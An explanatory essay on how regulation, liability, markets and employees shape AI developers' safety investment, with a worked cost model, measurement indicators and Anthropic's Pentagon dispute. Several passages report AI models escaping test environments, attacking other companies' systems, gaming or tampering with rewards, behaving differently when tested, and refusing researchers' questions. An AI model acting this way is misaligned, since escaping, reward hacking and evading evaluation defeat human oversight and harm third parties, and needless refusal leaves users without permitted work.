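# How to make AI developers invest enough in safety: employees' ethics, regulation, liability and market incentives

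## What adequate investment in safety means and why companies may fall short

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) decide, within legal limits, how much to spend on keeping their systems from causing harm. The harms include bad legal advice from a chatbot, fraud, break-ins to computer networks and, many researchers believe, accidents that could kill very large numbers of people. Safety work costs money and slows a product down, and much of its benefit goes to people who never pay the company anything. Economists have studied the same problem in ordinary products since at least the 1970s, and they expect a company to spend too little when other people bear part of the damage. Pressure to spend more can come from customers and investors who prefer careful companies, courts that award damages (liability), regulators who write rules, agreements between competitors, and employees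 who are reluctant to do work they consider dangerous or wrong.

Pushing AI developers to invest more in safety makes sense only if we have some idea of how much would be enough. Economics has a fairly exact definition of "enough", but it helps to know first what the money buys.

### What safety investment consists of, and what it costs

Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time, including the cost of delay, that a company spends on making harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, list the main items in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). A developer has to collect and clean data, test the system, study its likely effects on society and sometimes do the technical research needed to make it reliable. It may also have to give up performance, as when a maker of self-driving cars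 caps their speed, or a line of business, as when a company declines to build a facial recognition system that could undermine civil liberties.

Delay can cost more than any of these. The first company to market can patent its methods or keep them secret, keep customers who find it hard to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals do. Extra testing puts some of these advantages at risk. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that they assume being first is an advantage and do not prove it. Latecomers can copy the leader's research, see which products sell and wait for the rules to settle, and some studies of other industries find that entering late is often more profitable. If being first is worth little, investing in safety costs much less than it appears to.

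OpenAI's accounts from the summer of 2026 give some idea of the scale of investment that safety can require. In July, its models escaped a sealed test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. It also extended its automated monitoring of models at work, which it estimated takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run, for a model called Astra, until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

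Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, invested mostly staff and time. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reports that it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while its product teams paused most new features. In February it discarded three days of training because a model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults. This account and OpenAI's are the companies' own, and neither gives a dollar figure, but they do show that the existing incentives are well above zero. OpenAI's pause followed a public accident, but Anthropic's freeze came three months before it disclosed any incident, because its own staff had found faults.

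Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Nobody can tell from the percentage alone whether that is too little or too much. Safety investment is adequate when one more dollar would prevent just one dollar of expected harm to everyone affected, where expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Below that level, another dollar would prevent more than a dollar of expected harm, and above it, the money would do more good elsewhere.

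Askell and colleagues use a looser standard. They call development responsible if most people would find the risks tolerable, given how severe the harm could be, and would accept the evidence behind the risk estimates. The second condition matters because a company can pass a cost-benefit test by assuming that the danger is small.

### Why the ordinary incentives may be weak

Askell and colleagues begin with three reasons for a company that cares only about profit to make its products safe. Customers avoid a product they know is dangerous or pay less for it, and an accident damages the maker's reputation. Courts can order the company to compensate people it has hurt. Regulators can fine the company or keep the product off the market. If markets worked well and everyone were fully informed about the expected harm, these pressures would lead companies to invest the amount in safety that is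 best for society. The argument for intervening depends on how far AI departs from those conditions.

AI companies know much more about the risks of their systems than customers, courts or regulators do, a situation called an information asymmetry. Buyers cannot inspect a large neural network, just as airline passengers cannot inspect flight software, so they cannot tell which system is safer and pay more for it. They could wait to see which systems cause accidents, but people would be harmed first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes how much companies keep private, including training data, safety problems found during development and the results of internal tests. Some of this secrecy has legitimate grounds, such as protecting trade secrets or security. Outsiders cannot easily get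 round it by building a comparable model, since that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

But both sides share some of this ignorance. Developers cannot reliably explain why a model produces a given output, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. A company may therefore underinvest in good faith because it overrates the safety of its product. Disclosure does little to solve this problem, since the company lacks accurate information to disclose. Similarly, regulators who cannot measure the risk may write rules that are too strict or too lax.

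The second large departure is the externality, a harm that falls on people who are neither the company nor its customers. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. AI creates many externalities. When a court buys software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, the defendants suffer from its biases. When someone uses an image generator to make sexual pictures of a real person without consent, an example from Bengio and colleagues, the victim may never have dealt with the company. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) points out that injured bystanders have less leverage than dissatisfied users because they can't take their business elsewhere.

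Other harms are so spread out, or arrive so late, that nobody can trace them to one company. One example is a general loss of trust in what people read online. Future generations cannot penalise anybody for the harms they inherit. Even when all the parties are in the market, the price may not reflect the full value of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a company that supplies an AI model to other businesses may invest too little in safety because it does not receive the whole benefit.

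Regulation could fill the gap, but it is hard to do well. Regulators need detailed technical knowledge, companies can move to another country, and a badly designed rule can hold back useful products or even raise the risk. Askell and colleagues found little regulation aimed at AI in 2019, but by early 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that a few jurisdictions were turning voluntary practices into legal requirements. Legislation still lags behind the technology, because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month while major laws take years to pass.

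The speed of AI progress also affects which measures can work. Ex ante measures, such as rules and audits, act before harm occurs. Ex post measures, such as lawsuits and lost customers, act afterwards, so they influence a company's decisions only if it anticipates them. Askell and colleagues consider the possibility that AI progress will jump, suddenly putting one developer years ahead. Customers and courts would then react too slowly to matter, so Askell and colleagues conclude that ex ante measures may be more effective. Weil, by contrast, prefers liability because experts disagree so widely about the dangers of AI that legislators have no agreed basis for a rule, whereas courts can base damages on the injury that actually happened. The two positions are compatible if they concern different accidents. Weil's argument is strong, but only for accidents that leave plaintiffs, a solvent defendant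 and a working court.

Competition can weaken all these incentives further by causing a race to the bottom, in which companies cut back on safety in turn because each fears falling behind the others.

Askell and colleagues assume throughout that companies care only about profit, though they say they do not believe this. People run, fund and staff these companies, and most people would rather not hurt anyone. They think such motives nearly always favour more care, so a profit-only analysis describes a "worst case scenario". They also warn that the assumption can become self-fulfilling if companies come to see themselves as caring only about profit.

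A company that cares only about profit is probably not the worst case, because it at least weighs its risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal study of AI developers, points to psychological biases common in young, venture-funded companies, and managers who underrate their risks will spend less on safety than their company's own profits would justify. Good intentions can also lead a developer to move faster, since one that believes its rivals are careless has an unselfish reason to develop the technology before they do.

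The conclusion that companies underinvest in safety rests mainly on economic theory and experience in other industries. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and in the following year's review, Bengio and colleagues still say only that companies "may" lack sufficient incentive. The theory gives good reason to expect a shortfall, but no estimate of its size at any particular company.

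### An imaginary company

The example below uses invented numbers to show how large a shortfall in safety investment can become. They are not estimates of any real developer's risk.

The company is about to release an AI system that could cause one serious accident. The accident would do $10bn of harm, counting everyone it affects. If the company spends nothing on safety, the probability of the accident is 10%. Spending lowers the probability, steeply at first and then more slowly, because the company fixes the easiest problems first:

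p(s) = 0.10 × exp(−s/$100m)

Here s is safety investment and p(s) is the probability that remains. Because the curve is exponential, every additional $100m cuts the remaining risk by about 63%, and every $69m halves it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), an economist's study of what society should pay to avoid extinction, uses a curve of the same shape.

Society bears two costs, the safety spending and the expected harm, and the adequate level is the s that makes their sum as small as possible:

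total cost = s + p(s) × $10bn

One more dollar of spending adds exactly one dollar to the first term. To find how much it takes off the second, one needs the slope of the curve, and an exponential curve falls at a rate proportional to its height. So the next dollar prevents p(s) × $10bn ÷ $100m of expected harm, which is 100 × p(s) dollars. At the start, with p at 10%, that comes to $10 of harm prevented for each dollar spent, an excellent bargain. The bargain worsens as the risk falls, and it breaks even when

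100 × p(s) = 1, that is, p(s) = 1%.

The company has to bring the risk down from 10% to 1%, a factor of ten, so exp(−s/$100m) must equal 1/10. Taking natural logarithms gives

s = $100m × ln(10) ≈ $230m.

Society does best, then, by spending about $230m and accepting a 1% risk. Reducing the risk further, to 0.5%, would cost another $69m and prevent only $50m of expected harm.

The company does a different sum, because it does not bear the whole $10bn. Its exposure, the part of the harm from an accident that ends up as a cost to the company itself, is $3bn: lost customers, damages, fines, a lower share price. The other $7bn stays with bystanders, with customers who never find out what hurt them, and with victims who cannot prove their case. (Exposure also stops at what a company is able to pay, though *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds little evidence that this limit already distorts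 the choices of the major developers, and puts more weight on short-term competitive pressure.) The company minimises

s + p(s) × $3bn

and the same steps lead to a stopping point of p(s) = $100m ÷ $3bn ≈ 3.3%, and to

s = $100m × ln(3) ≈ $110m.

The company spends a little less than half the adequate amount, which leaves more than three times as much risk as adequate spending would. This is not a mistake if the company counts only its own costs and losses, because raising its spending to $230m would cost another $120m and reduce its own expected losses by only $70m. The same $120m would reduce the expected harm to everyone by $233m.

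The table repeats the calculation for other values of exposure. If exposure is above $1bn, the company spends $100m × ln(exposure ÷ $1bn). Otherwise it spends nothing, because even the first dollar would not pay for itself.

| Company's exposure | Safety investment | Risk that remains | Expected harm to everyone | Investment plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn or less | $0 | 10% | $1,000m | $1,000m |
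| $3bn | $110m | 3.3% | $333m | $443m |
| $5bn | $161m | 2% | $200m | $361m |
| $10bn | $230m | 1% | $100m | $330m |

(Illustration, not an estimate.)

The first increases in exposure bring most of the benefit, so a measure can be worth having even if it works imperfectly. Raising exposure from $1bn to $3bn saves society a net $557m, while raising it from $5bn to the full $10bn saves $31m.

Every lever affects this calculation in one of three ways. It can change the company's exposure, as lawsuits and the loss of customers after an accident do. It can set a minimum that applies regardless of exposure, such as a rule requiring the company to spend $230m or show that the risk is no higher than 1%. Or it can change what safety costs the company. Suppose that for each dollar of safety spending, the company also loses a dollar of profit to rivals who release sooner. Safety then costs the company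 twice as much, so it spends only $41m and leaves the risk at 6.7%. The adequate level for society is still about $230m, because the rivals gain the profit that the company loses. An agreement that holds the rivals to the same timetable removes that extra cost. Employees can also lower the cost of safety if they demand higher pay to work on a careless project, because each dollar of safety spending then saves the company something in wages.

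### What the formula leaves out

The example assumes a known starting probability, but nobody knows it, and the adequate level of spending depends on it. That level would be about $300m with a starting probability of 20%, $161m with 5%, and zero with 1%. People who disagree about the danger will therefore disagree about the budget even if they accept every step of the reasoning. A company's spending also depends on what its managers believe. If they put the starting probability at 5% when the truth is 10%, and the company's exposure is $3bn, it spends $41m and leaves a real risk of 6.7%. Making it pay for the full $10bn would raise its spending to $161m, still short of the adequate $230m, because greater exposure corrects the company's incentives but not its managers' estimate of the risk.

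How well safety spending works is just as uncertain. If it took $200m instead of $100m to cut the risk by 63%, the adequate level would rise to $322m. If it took $1bn, the adequate level would drop to zero and the 10% risk would remain. A low figure is therefore not necessarily reassuring, because it can mean that the available methods are poor. Jones also allows for the possibility that spending cannot remove part of the risk. Lacking better information, he sets that part at one half in his main case. For the imaginary company, this assumption gives an adequate level of $161m and a remaining risk of 6%, or $600m of expected harm. The sensible question is then whether to release the system, which the formula cannot answer because it leaves out the system's value. Askell and colleagues count a willingness to abandon a project as part of responsible development.

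Averaging over many risks makes sense for losses of $10bn, which a society can absorb, but it works least well for irreversible harm such as extinction, which can happen only once. Jones starts from the value US agencies place on a life when they set safety policy, about $10m. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than US output per head in a year. In his main case, with a 1% extinction risk over ten years, he finds that society should spend 15.8% of its income on reducing the risk, even without counting future generations. The average over many combinations of assumptions is above 8%, though the right amount is nothing in some cases where the risk is low and spending achieves little.

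*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar order of magnitude with a different model. Even with risk estimates at the bottom of the expert range, a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger. The paper compares this with an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications concern safety and calls the underinvestment "colossal". Because the estimate measures publications rather than spending, the comparison is better evidence that underinvestment exists than of how large it is. Both studies consider what a whole society should spend, so neither provides a budget for a single company.

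The possibility of an accident that leaves no customers or courts affects which ways of restraining a company can work. Almost all of the imaginary company's $3bn of exposure consists of costs imposed after an accident, and in this case nobody would be left to impose them. Whatever restrains a company from causing that kind of harm has to act beforehand.

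## Finding out how much a company invests in safety

Outsiders cannot look up how much an AI company invests in safety, so they have to estimate it from scattered evidence, such as a percentage in a blog post or a batch of job advertisements. This evidence may be getting scarcer. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) are disclosing less, and independent tests do not always confirm what they report.

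Six indicators of a company's investment in safety are worth tracking: the number of safety staff, the share of computing power used for safety, days of testing before release, access for outside testers, fixes made after tests, and delayed releases. Most of them measure effort, and a company can make a large effort without lowering the risk much.

### Spending and results

Suppose that $60m of the imaginary company's $110m went on reports and demonstrations that had no effect on the risk. The budget would look the same from outside, but the remaining risk would be 6.1% instead of 3.3%. (Illustration, not an estimate.)

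The results of safety work are harder to observe than the spending on it. Serious accidents are rare, so a clean record is weak evidence, because a company with a 10% chance of an accident avoids it nine times out of ten. Experiments that compare models with and without a safety measure are more informative. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty training environments, tasks on which a model can earn its reward by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree. This is evidence that removing faulty environments lowers the risk, although Anthropic ran the experiment itself. It does not show that the risk is now low, since other Claude models had already broken into real systems.

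Outsiders also can't see much of the safety work that companies do. Anyone can read a research paper, but few people can see how well a company guards its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates nine AI companies, leaves out spending on such security because companies rarely disclose it. Anthropic discarded some training in February, but its account of this dates from August. If outsiders reward only the work they can see, companies have a reason to move money to that work.

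### Staff

Company statements, job advertisements and press reports all contain headcount figures, but most of these show changes in staff numbers rather than totals. OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, reported that Anthropic was hiring 32 safety and security specialists in July 2026. The company might never fill those posts, or might only be replacing people who had left. The posts also concerned misuse by customers, from weapons to financial fraud, so they reveal little about how many people work on the problem of models acting against their instructions. Departures matter as much as hiring. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as a person) had left.

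Outsiders can only partly check figures such as the 150 or so product engineers whom Anthropic moved to security, reliability and privacy work. The engineers moved as part of a security drive that began in early April 2026, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. But when the company reported the move on 31 August, ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented it as current, alongside the company's response to the break-ins it had disclosed in July. If all 150 stayed for three months, the company invested about 37 person-years, whereas a permanent transfer would amount to 150 person-years every year.

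Outsiders can check the dates in Anthropic's post and whether its product announcements from that spring show new features becoming rarer, as the company says. But they can't confirm the figure of 150 engineers or how long each one stayed, and they can't work out what share of the staff that was, because Anthropic gives no total. "Reliability" is also a vague category, because keeping a service running pleases paying customers whether or not it makes anyone safer. An auditor with access could verify the specific changes that Anthropic lists from the drive, such as blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default.

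### Computing power

Companies use different totals to calculate the percentage of computing power they devote to safety. Anthropic's 6% is a share of the computing power it uses for research and development, which excludes what it uses to serve customers. OpenAI's 20% is the computing power that safety monitoring adds to what the monitored models use, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The figures therefore don't show that OpenAI invests three times as much as Anthropic.

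News reports can make the figures even less clear. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reported that Anthropic devotes 6% to 12% of its computing resources to "safety monitoring". According to EconoTimes, the 12% is research and development that AI itself carries out, which is a separate category from safety.

The 6% gives only an upper limit on safety research spending in dollars. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10bn on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Six percent of that is about $600m. If the week in July was typical, safety research must have cost less than this, because part of the $10bn paid for serving customers.

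It also helps to know whether a company takes the computing power for safety research from its customers or from capability research, which makes models more powerful. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a developer that divides its computing power among these three uses. Taking computing power from capability research delays new capabilities and gives safety researchers more time, while taking it from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. In the baseline, taking computing power from customers for safety research, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a less pessimistic assumption. The best plan tested that also cuts capability research improves on this by no more than one percentage point. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts,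 but they are a reason not to dismiss a company's safety work merely because its next AI model is released on schedule.

No published estimate from 2025 or 2026 reliably gives the share of a frontier developer's total spending or staff that goes to safety. Anthropic's 6% comes closest, but it is the company's own estimate and covers only one resource in one week. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes using the allocation of computing power as a public measure. The company plans to host independent evaluators who would monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

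### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made a much larger promise in July 2023, when it said it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team that would try to solve the problem within four years.

The words "to date" matter because the total grows so fast. OpenAI's spending on computing has roughly tripled each year, according to You. If OpenAI had set aside 20 of 100 chips in July 2023 and its stock of chips had also tripled each year, those 20 would be about 7% of the total after one year and less than 1% after three.

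OpenAI also did not specify the timing. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team, who said its members never learned whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1–2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. OpenAI had also pledged the computing power to the problem rather than to the team, and said it expected "many teams to contribute", so it could count work done elsewhere in the company.

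Kahn spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work, and all said the team never received close to 20%. It got far less through the ordinary quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Five of the people Kahn spoke to said the shortage grew worse after November 2023. That month Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, voted as a board member to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. They said that with Sutskever gone, nobody on the team had enough influence to argue for its share.

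Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, which was less than a year old, and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members within the company. Goldman (2024) relayed a report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research efforts.

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. But the sources agreed on the main point, and Leike had complained of the shortage under his own name. The team clearly did not get what most readers of the announcement would have expected. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the four years run until July 2027 and other teams' work might count. To be checkable, the pledge would have needed to set a yearly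 minimum, list the teams whose work counted and give an outsider access to the figures.

### Testing, fixes and delays

Outsiders usually have to infer how many days a developer spent testing a model from dates in the model card (the document a developer publishes about a new model) and in outside testers' reports. A longer test is also not always better. A week spent testing a version that has tools and lacks the usual refusals may reveal more about a model's dangerous abilities than a month spent on the finished product. Testing can even cause harm, and it would still count as safety investment if a reader only counted days. For example, the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July happened during security evaluations with a misconfigured test environment.

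Companies often name the outsiders who test their models. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and METR, an independent evaluator. The testers' own reports are a better source, because a list of names doesn't show how long they had, what they could see or whether they were free to publish bad news. Their independence also matters, and the Future of Life Institute now asks companies about evaluators' financial and governance ties to the developer and their commercial dependence on it.

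Fixes are closer to a result, because they show that somebody acted on a test. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the two government bodies with materially improving the company's security, though this is again the company's own account. The number of fixes is hard to interpret, because a long list could come from thorough testing or from a carelessly built product. A company can also find a fault and leave it in place. Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about training environments as false alarms, which kept faulty environments in use for longer. The best check is for the same testers to look for the fault again.

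A delayed release costs a company money, so it is harder to fake than a press statement as a sign of commitment to safety. But the reason for a delay is hard to know, because companies also delay products that are unfinished or that they lack the chips to run. Governments can also force a pause, which doesn't show that the company itself was willing to wait. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026, within days of its release.

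### What a rating can add

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tries to bring such clues together in its Index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, it collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the nine companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, made up of 37 indicators, against absolute standards rather than against one another. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the areas, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0. The table shows the overall results and those for three of the six areas.

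| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
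| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

(The institute's full report gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text. A score of 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+.)

The institute says it cannot verify what companies tell it and struggles to distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. When xAI failed to answer the survey for the first time since the first edition, its grade fell from a D to an F. Part of the fall may reflect the missing answers, but the reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at the company.

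The averaging also lets openness make up for poor preparation, because information sharing counts as much as existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Every company did better on information sharing than on existential safety. One of the indicators records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe, which measures agreement with a policy more than investment. The experts also decided for themselves how to weight each indicator, and not all of them graded every area. The difference between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud therefore means nothing, though the gap between the top three companies and the rest is probably real. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model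 performs in use. The institute publishes the evidence behind the grades, including the survey answers, which may be more useful than the grades.

### A checklist

These questions apply to any company's claim about its safety investment:

- What is the total, and what period does the figure cover?
- Is the change permanent? If staff or chips came from other work, when do they go back?
- Who outside the company can confirm the figure, and does the company pay them?
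- What could outside testers see, and could they publish without permission?
- Which faults did the tests find, and did a second test show that the fixes worked?
- Has the company delayed or dropped anything profitable for the sake of safety when no government forced it to?
- Did it do what it promised a year ago? Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, for example, sets out goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy that a reader can save and compare with later reports.

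Safety spending is more likely to be for show if a company announces a new team but never reports what resources the team received, or if its safety tests never change a release. It is also a bad sign when managers refuse safety staff the resources they ask for and the people in charge of safety resign, or when the company withdraws a promise once keeping it might become expensive. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits.

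## Using customers and investors

The prospect of losing customers makes a company invest in safety only if those customers care about the danger, usually because an accident would cost them money or embarrass them. They must also be able to tell a safer product from a riskier one and to switch to another supplier. If any of these conditions fails, investing in safety has little effect on the company's sales.

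Suppose that lost business makes up $1bn of the imaginary company's $3bn exposure. If its customers had no alternative supplier, its exposure would fall to $2bn. It would then invest $69m instead of $110m and leave the risk at 5%. Now suppose that customers could see the risk and leave freely, including those who currently never find out what hurt them, and that this added $1bn to the company's exposure. With $4bn at stake it would invest $139m and leave the risk at 2.5%. That is still far below the adequate $230m, because most of the other $6bn of harm falls on people who never bought anything from the company. (Illustration, not an estimate.)

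### A model of a provider and its clients

Many people use an AI model through another business, such as a travel agency whose chatbot runs on it. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation may suffer or it may have to pay a fine. Tsoy models such a market, with one provider and several competing client firms. The clients bear all the costs of accidents, so the provider gains from safety only if clients will pay more for a safer model.

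The companies move in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each client bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each client decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The clients decide how much to produce and compete for consumers.

Every company looks ahead to the later steps. When a client decides how much training to add, it weighs the cost of accidents against the cost of training and aims for the total amount of training, k, that minimises

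A × b ÷ k^β + λ × k

Here b is the safety penalty, meaning how much accidents add to the client's costs when the model has had little training. A is the amount of profit the client loses when its cost per unit rises by a dollar, and it depends on the size of the market and the strength of competition. β describes how quickly accidents become rarer as training increases, and λ is the price of one more unit of training. The client stops when another unit would save exactly what it costs, which happens at

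k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

With β = 1, bA = 100 and λ = 1, the formula gives k = 10. Doubling the penalty b raises k to about 14, which means about 41% more safety training and about 29% fewer accidents.

The k in this formula includes the provider's training. If that training is worth 4 units to a client, the client adds only 6 of its own to reach 10. Extra training by the provider therefore saves clients money, but it makes the finished product safer only once the provider's contribution exceeds 10 units.

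Tsoy finds that competing clients tend to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. A client with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, which helps that client but not the industry as a whole. Suppose the client in the example is one of five that sell fairly similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's similarity scale from 0 to 1). By Tsoy's formulas, the most profitable level for the industry is then about 6.5, compared with the 10 that each client chooses. But 10 may still be too little, because neither industry profit nor Tsoy's main measure of welfare includes the harm that accidents do to consumers. More competition can also reduce safety, because additional clients lower each one's profits and therefore the amount it is willing to invest.

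The provider, by contrast, may invest too little. Its training benefits every client, but it must bargain for its fees, so it receives only part of the gain. If clients pay a fixed subscription, bargaining splits the gain equally, and the provider's data are moderately useful for the clients' tasks (ρ = 0.5 in Tsoy's notation), the provider invests less than a quarter of what would be best for the industry. Clients that do some of their own training make up the difference at greater expense, while clients that rely entirely on the provider may end up with a less safe product. Clients would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but each bargains separately.

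Tsoy's model covers everyday errors such as toxic or unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risk. Its analysis of regulation assumes perfect enforcement. The main version has only one provider, so a dissatisfied client can stop using AI but cannot switch to a competitor. Clients in the model also know exactly how much safety they are buying, unlike real customers. The model is therefore most useful for explaining how a business embarrassed by AI errors puts pressure on its supplier, and is of little help in judging whether the supplier's customers can recognise danger.

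### Whether customers punish incidents

Real AI developers do have competitors, and some of their customers could leave quickly. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of almost $4.6bn, and neither had a long-term commitment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Between them, those two could have taken away about $1.1bn a year. Most of Anthropic's revenue also depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains. A worried customer does not even have to cancel a contract, since it can just send Claude less work. (In Tsoy's model, charging by use also leads the provider to invest less in safety than a fixed subscription would.)

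It is harder to tell whether customers use this power to reward safety. The third quarter of 2026 is a rough test, because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July and Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own later that month. Anthropic's revenue still rose 47% from the previous quarter, to $16.96bn, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought this was a weak quarter compared with OpenAI's, but attributed this to unpopular Claude models, problems with data retention and the quality of OpenAI's Astra, rather than to safety.

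OpenAI had no apparent trouble winning business just after its models had attacked another company, which suggests that customers weren't punishing incidents severely. But both companies had incidents, and total revenue doesn't show which customers left or would otherwise have spent more. At most, we can conclude that demand for better models outweighed any business lost because of the incidents.

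Reputation can also be a poor incentive because competitors share it. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring a public backlash, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A careless company would then bear only part of the reputational damage it causes, and the rest would fall on careful companies. If buyers can tell careful companies from careless ones, more of the damage falls on the company at fault.

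### A customer that wanted fewer restrictions

Customers sometimes penalise a company for being too cautious. In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200m contract with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. It loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

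Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses a court opinion to date the dispute that followed. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

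Anthropic lost more than the department's own business because the department, unlike an ordinary customer, could also make other companies stop buying. According to Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*, defence contractors now have to certify that they do not use Anthropic's models in military work. The $200m contract was equal to about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, but that excludes whatever the contractors would have spent.

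The department relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August a federal judge in California called the designation under one law "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ.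 To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

The department had its own safety argument. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government had evidence of Claude refusing to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Officials considered a model that might refuse an order unreliable, and they feared that a refusal during a military operation could cost lives.

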